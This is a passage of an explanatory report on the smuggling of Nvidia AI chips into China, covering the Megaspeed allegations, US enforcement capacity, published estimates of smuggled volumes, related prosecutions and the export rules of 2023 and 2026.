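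Nvidia had much more opportunity to check Megaspeed than to check buyers of a few A100s. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia asks bulk buyers for at least three years of company records and proof that most of their managers and owners are not Chinese nationals. A company with a history going back to 2015 could meet the first requirement even if it had only recently entered the cloud business. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026) reports that Nvidia also inspected Megaspeed's hardware, and that Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs.

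That assurance looks doubtful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold through its hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they held no Megaspeed equipment. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, except for parts that the Commerce Department later allowed. Yet Malaysian trade records list at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, among Megaspeed's imports that November. This was more than twice the number that Grunewald and Aird had expected a front company to buy in a year. Partners may have been delivering hardware that Nvidia had sold them earlier, but even then Nvidia's ban would not have stopped the supply.

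Megaspeed has consistently rejected the accusation. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations. Nvidia said that investigators had "debunked" the claim. But the US case was still open. According to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), the Justice Department had taken over a criminal investigation after federal agents visited the company in June 2025.

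CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. Later that month the United States barred the company from buying advanced chips. Megaspeed had also become less definite about whether it had complied with the export controls, which AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026) reported it was now investigating.

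## What the trade showed about enforcement and scale

In their Reuters article, Ye and colleagues presented evidence that a small buyer in Hong Kong or mainland China could get a few A100s without much trouble. Ten vendors described such sales as easy, and a university department had bought four cards. Ye and colleagues did not claim that the export controls were failing, and said they could not estimate how many A100s and H100s were reaching China or how much of the demand they met.

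A reporter could hardly have produced such an estimate by asking around an electronics market. A company that wanted 2,000 GPUs would probably have gone to a broker, and a reporter in SEG Plaza would not have heard about the purchase. The article therefore gives a rough minimum for the size of the trade but no maximum.

### The replies of 2023

The US Commerce Department told Reuters that the controls had a "substantial impact" on China's access to high-end chips. It called reports of illicit attempts to get them "not a surprise" and said it investigated alleged violations. The Reuters article gives no figures from the department. Nvidia's lost sales would have been much easier to count than the chips traders were carrying into China.

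Nvidia replied that it did not allow exports of either chip to China and instead supplied slower substitutes that complied with US law. This reply addressed Nvidia's own sales, but none of the vendors had said that Nvidia supplied them directly. China's State Council Information Office and industry ministry did not respond.

Shanghai analyst Charlie Chai thought the US government was probably not too concerned about small transactions. He expected stricter enforcement only if China caught up enough to pose a greater threat.

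### A few cards against 30,000

The research firm TrendForce estimated that a GPT-like model would need more than 30,000 A100s. At the Huaqiangbei price of $20,000 each, 30,000 cards would have cost $600 million. China's largest technology companies could have paid that, since they had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's legal chips. But a buyer who got four cards at a time would have needed 7,500 purchases, and would then have had to connect thousands of loose cards of uncertain origin, without warranties.

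The Shenzhen trade was useful to start-ups and university departments but almost irrelevant to anyone trying to build a rival to GPT-4. Large developers were legally ordering the A800, and in 2023 those orders were better evidence for the claim that the controls were failing than the sales in Huaqiangbei were.

### The first estimates

Grunewald and Aird guessed in October 2023 that hundreds of controlled AI chips would be smuggled into China that year, with a 95 percent interval from 25 to 5,000. Later that month, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a best guess of "likely in the hundreds, but plausibly in the low thousands" in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023).

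The agreement between the two papers' estimates means little, because Erich Grunewald co-wrote both. Both papers also cite the Reuters article and the video of four H100s as evidence of smuggling, so they can't independently confirm what Reuters found. Their estimates are informed guesses about a trade that nobody had measured, and the top of the 95 percent interval is 200 times the bottom.

Even so, the guesses suggest that the trade was small compared with the number of A100s in China. One estimate put that number at 40,000 to 50,000 in May 2023, and another put it at 200,000. If smugglers brought in 500 chips that year, that would equal about 1 percent of the lower estimate and 0.25 percent of the higher one. Even 5,000 chips would have been about a tenth of the lower estimate.

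### What BIS could check

BIS had few ways to find out whether these guesses were right. In 2021 it carried out about 1,000 end-use checks, in 49 countries and for every kind of controlled product. In nine out of ten, officials checked after shipment that the goods had arrived and that the buyer was using them as declared. The rest were checks on buyers before BIS granted a licence. These did not apply to an A100 sold to a company in Singapore, because that sale needed no licence.

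Grunewald and Aird counted nine BIS export control officers stationed abroad. The one in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. About 240 of the bureau's 550 staff worked on enforcement, and because of the war in Ukraine, BIS was devoting many of its resources to controls on Russia. Its 2023 budget was $191 million. According to CNAS, its funding for export controls had grown after inflation by only about 2.5 percent since 2020, although BIS had taken on the chip rules in that time.

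BIS also kept no register of exported AI chips. An officer visiting a data centre in Malaysia could count the GPUs in the racks, but had no central record of their serial numbers or how many should have been there. Grunewald and Aird knew of no US enforcement work aimed specifically at AI chip smuggling. A strike force for sensitive technology, set up in February 2023, had led to charges against at least four people by August, but apparently none of the charges involved AI chips.

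Limited capacity may therefore partly explain what Chai saw as a lack of interest in small lots. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, since in either case no enforcement officials visit the stall.

### How many inspections it would take

CNAS proposed that exporters report the serial number and owner of every controlled chip. BIS would then pick chips at random and ask their owners to present them. To save on travel, an owner could mail the chip to a US commercial office at short notice.

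The number of inspections depends on the total number of exported chips, *S*, and the number missing, *N*. A chip picked at random is where it should be with probability 1 − *N*/*S*. The chance that *n* picks in a row are all where they should be is (1 − *N*/*S*) multiplied by itself *n* times. For BIS to have a probability *p* of finding at least one missing chip, that chance must fall to 1 − *p*, which gives:

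*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

CNAS assumed that 10,000 of a million controlled chips abroad were missing, and it required 90 percent confidence. The number of inspections needed is then ln(0.1)/ln(0.99), or about 229. CNAS wanted this level of confidence for every six-month period, so it doubled the number to about 460 a year and rounded it up to 500.

Smaller losses are much harder to find. If only 500 chips are missing, the denominator is ln(0.9995), or −0.0005, and BIS needs about 4,600 inspections. With 229, it would have only an 11 percent chance of finding even one of the 500. Had the programme existed in 2023, it would most likely have missed a trade of the size that CNAS estimated.

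CNAS accepted this because it wanted to detect losses large enough to equip a big AI cluster. It suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips, which would have covered a trading company's purchase of four A100s for a customer in Shenzhen. The calculations also assume that the register is complete and that no owner can pass off one chip as another. CNAS estimated that the full programme would cost about $11 million a year, far less than the $600 million for a single GPT-scale cluster at Shenzhen prices. In June 2025 it was still urging BIS to make companies report where controlled chips went.

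### The rule of October 2023

BIS instead began by restricting more chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a rule, effective 17 November 2023, that kept the licence requirement for all of China and changed the technical limits to cover the A800. The rule also required exporters to notify BIS about certain chips just below the new limits, and it exempted chips for consumer products.

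The requirement has also covered the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China since that date, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese firm could no longer legally buy A100s through its own branch in Singapore. A smuggler could still use a Singapore company with no Chinese parent on paper, so the rule did little to stop purchases through the kind of local firm the vendors had described.

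The rule probably made smuggling more attractive because it ended the legal supply of A800s and H800s. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in April 2025, when the Commerce Department required licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to meet the new limits. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between then and July.

### The estimates for 2024 and 2025

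CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. By then six news outlets had reported large deals, including single orders worth more than $100 million. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers who said how many GPUs they had in stock claimed an average of about 1,200 per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied about 100,000 H100s in total. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

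The research group Epoch AI estimated the computing power of smuggled chips as well as their number, using H100-equivalents based on speed in 8-bit calculations. An A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100, and the newer B200 as more than two. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

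| Source | Published | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | October 2023 | 2023 | hundreds (25 to 5,000) | not given |
| CNAS | October 2023 | 2023 | hundreds, plausibly low thousands | not given |
| Grunewald and Aird, forecast | October 2023 | 2025 | 5,500 (150 to 200,000) | not given |
| CNAS | June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | not given |
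| Epoch AI | April 2026 | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |

In 2023, TrendForce estimated that a GPT-like model would need 30,000 A100s, which equal roughly 9,500 H100s in computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about 70 times that. Those chips are spread among many owners, and the leading models of 2025 needed far more computing power than GPT-4, but smuggled chips could no longer be dismissed as too few to train a large model.

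Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or gone to China in 2024 and 2025, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of vendors in China by the volume each might sell. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, a much larger trade than the handful of cards that Reuters found.

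Both calculations are fragile. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the listed total, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is discovered, a figure it based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The vendor calculation uses parts of the CNAS model, so the two organisations' similar results for 2024 are not independent. But even the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2024, 66,000 chips, is 13 times the high end of Grunewald and Aird's range for 2023.

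### How the forecasts of 2023 held up

Grunewald and Aird's forecast of 5,500 chips for 2025 assumed that people linked to the Chinese state would aim for large-scale smuggling and that the United States would take no new measures against it. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is about 50 times higher, and the two intervals overlap only between 110,000 and 200,000 chips. Grunewald and Aird gave a one-in-five chance that smugglers would get more than 25,000 chips that year. Epoch AI's lower bound is more than four times that number of chips.

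The 2023 CNAS forecast of "thousands to tens of thousands" of smuggled chips a year also looks too low. Its reasons why smuggling would grow have held up better. They were a widening gap between legal and banned chips, rising Chinese demand and a rapid increase in the number of controlled chips in the world. The forecast could not have accounted for how many more kinds of chip Washington would ban, and each addition gave smugglers something new to sell.

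The guess of hundreds for 2023 is harder to judge because Epoch AI gives no separate figure for that year. The later growth does not prove the guess wrong, since smuggling could have been small in June 2023 and enormous eighteen months later.

### Prosecutions that reach back to 2022 and 2023

Court cases provide a little evidence about the earlier period. In August 2025 the United States charged two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* dates the alleged exports from October 2022 to July 2025. If that is right, the exports began about eight months before the Reuters article.

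The alleged method resembles what the Shenzhen vendors described. ALX sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but those companies never paid for them. The money came from firms in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million in January 2024. Investigators said they also found messages on the defendants' phones about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia. These allegations came from a complaint and had not yet been tested in court.

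Epoch AI estimates that the ALX case involved about 1,600 H100s. If shipments were spread evenly over the whole period, nearly 600 would fall in 2023, so one small company could account for all of the "hundreds". Shipments were probably uneven, because H100s were scarce in early 2023 and the one shipment that the department describes in detail dates from December 2024. The case still makes the upper part of the 2023 range look more likely than the lower part.

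Nvidia told the BBC that the case showed smuggling was a "nonstarter" (*Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*). That conclusion is odd, because the exports had allegedly continued for almost three years.

The Super Micro case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty three years later (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

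The $2.5 billion covers the servers that prosecutors say went to an intermediary company. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, all from April and May 2025, although it also alleges that most of the servers went there. The alleged starting date is striking because both groups of researchers judged smuggling to be small in October 2023. They may well have been right about the year they described.

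### The rule of November 2026

US export policy loosened in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips, including the A100 and H100. The bureau would now consider applications case by case, so a buyer in Shenzhen had some prospect of getting an A100 legally.

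By contrast, the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, where each chip's score is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. About 2,400 A100s would reach that threshold. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence.

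This part of the rule closes a legal alternative to smuggling, and it may push some Chinese companies back towards the underground market. Another part is directly relevant to the vendors' supply routes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them. Three years earlier, Grunewald and Aird had suggested considering such a requirement for likely transit countries, and their list included four of these five.

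The new list includes Singapore but not India or Taiwan, the other two places that the Shenzhen vendors named in 2023. American companies can still send chips to their own operations in the five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments. Those reports and the licence applications should give BIS part of the record of who owns the chips, which it lacked in 2023.

Within a week of the rule taking effect, Stan reports, sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres that served Chinese customers, and Shenzhen vendors still had B300 servers for sale. Some data centres in Asia were trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers. If they can't find enough customers, the chips they no longer need will become a new source of stock for smugglers.
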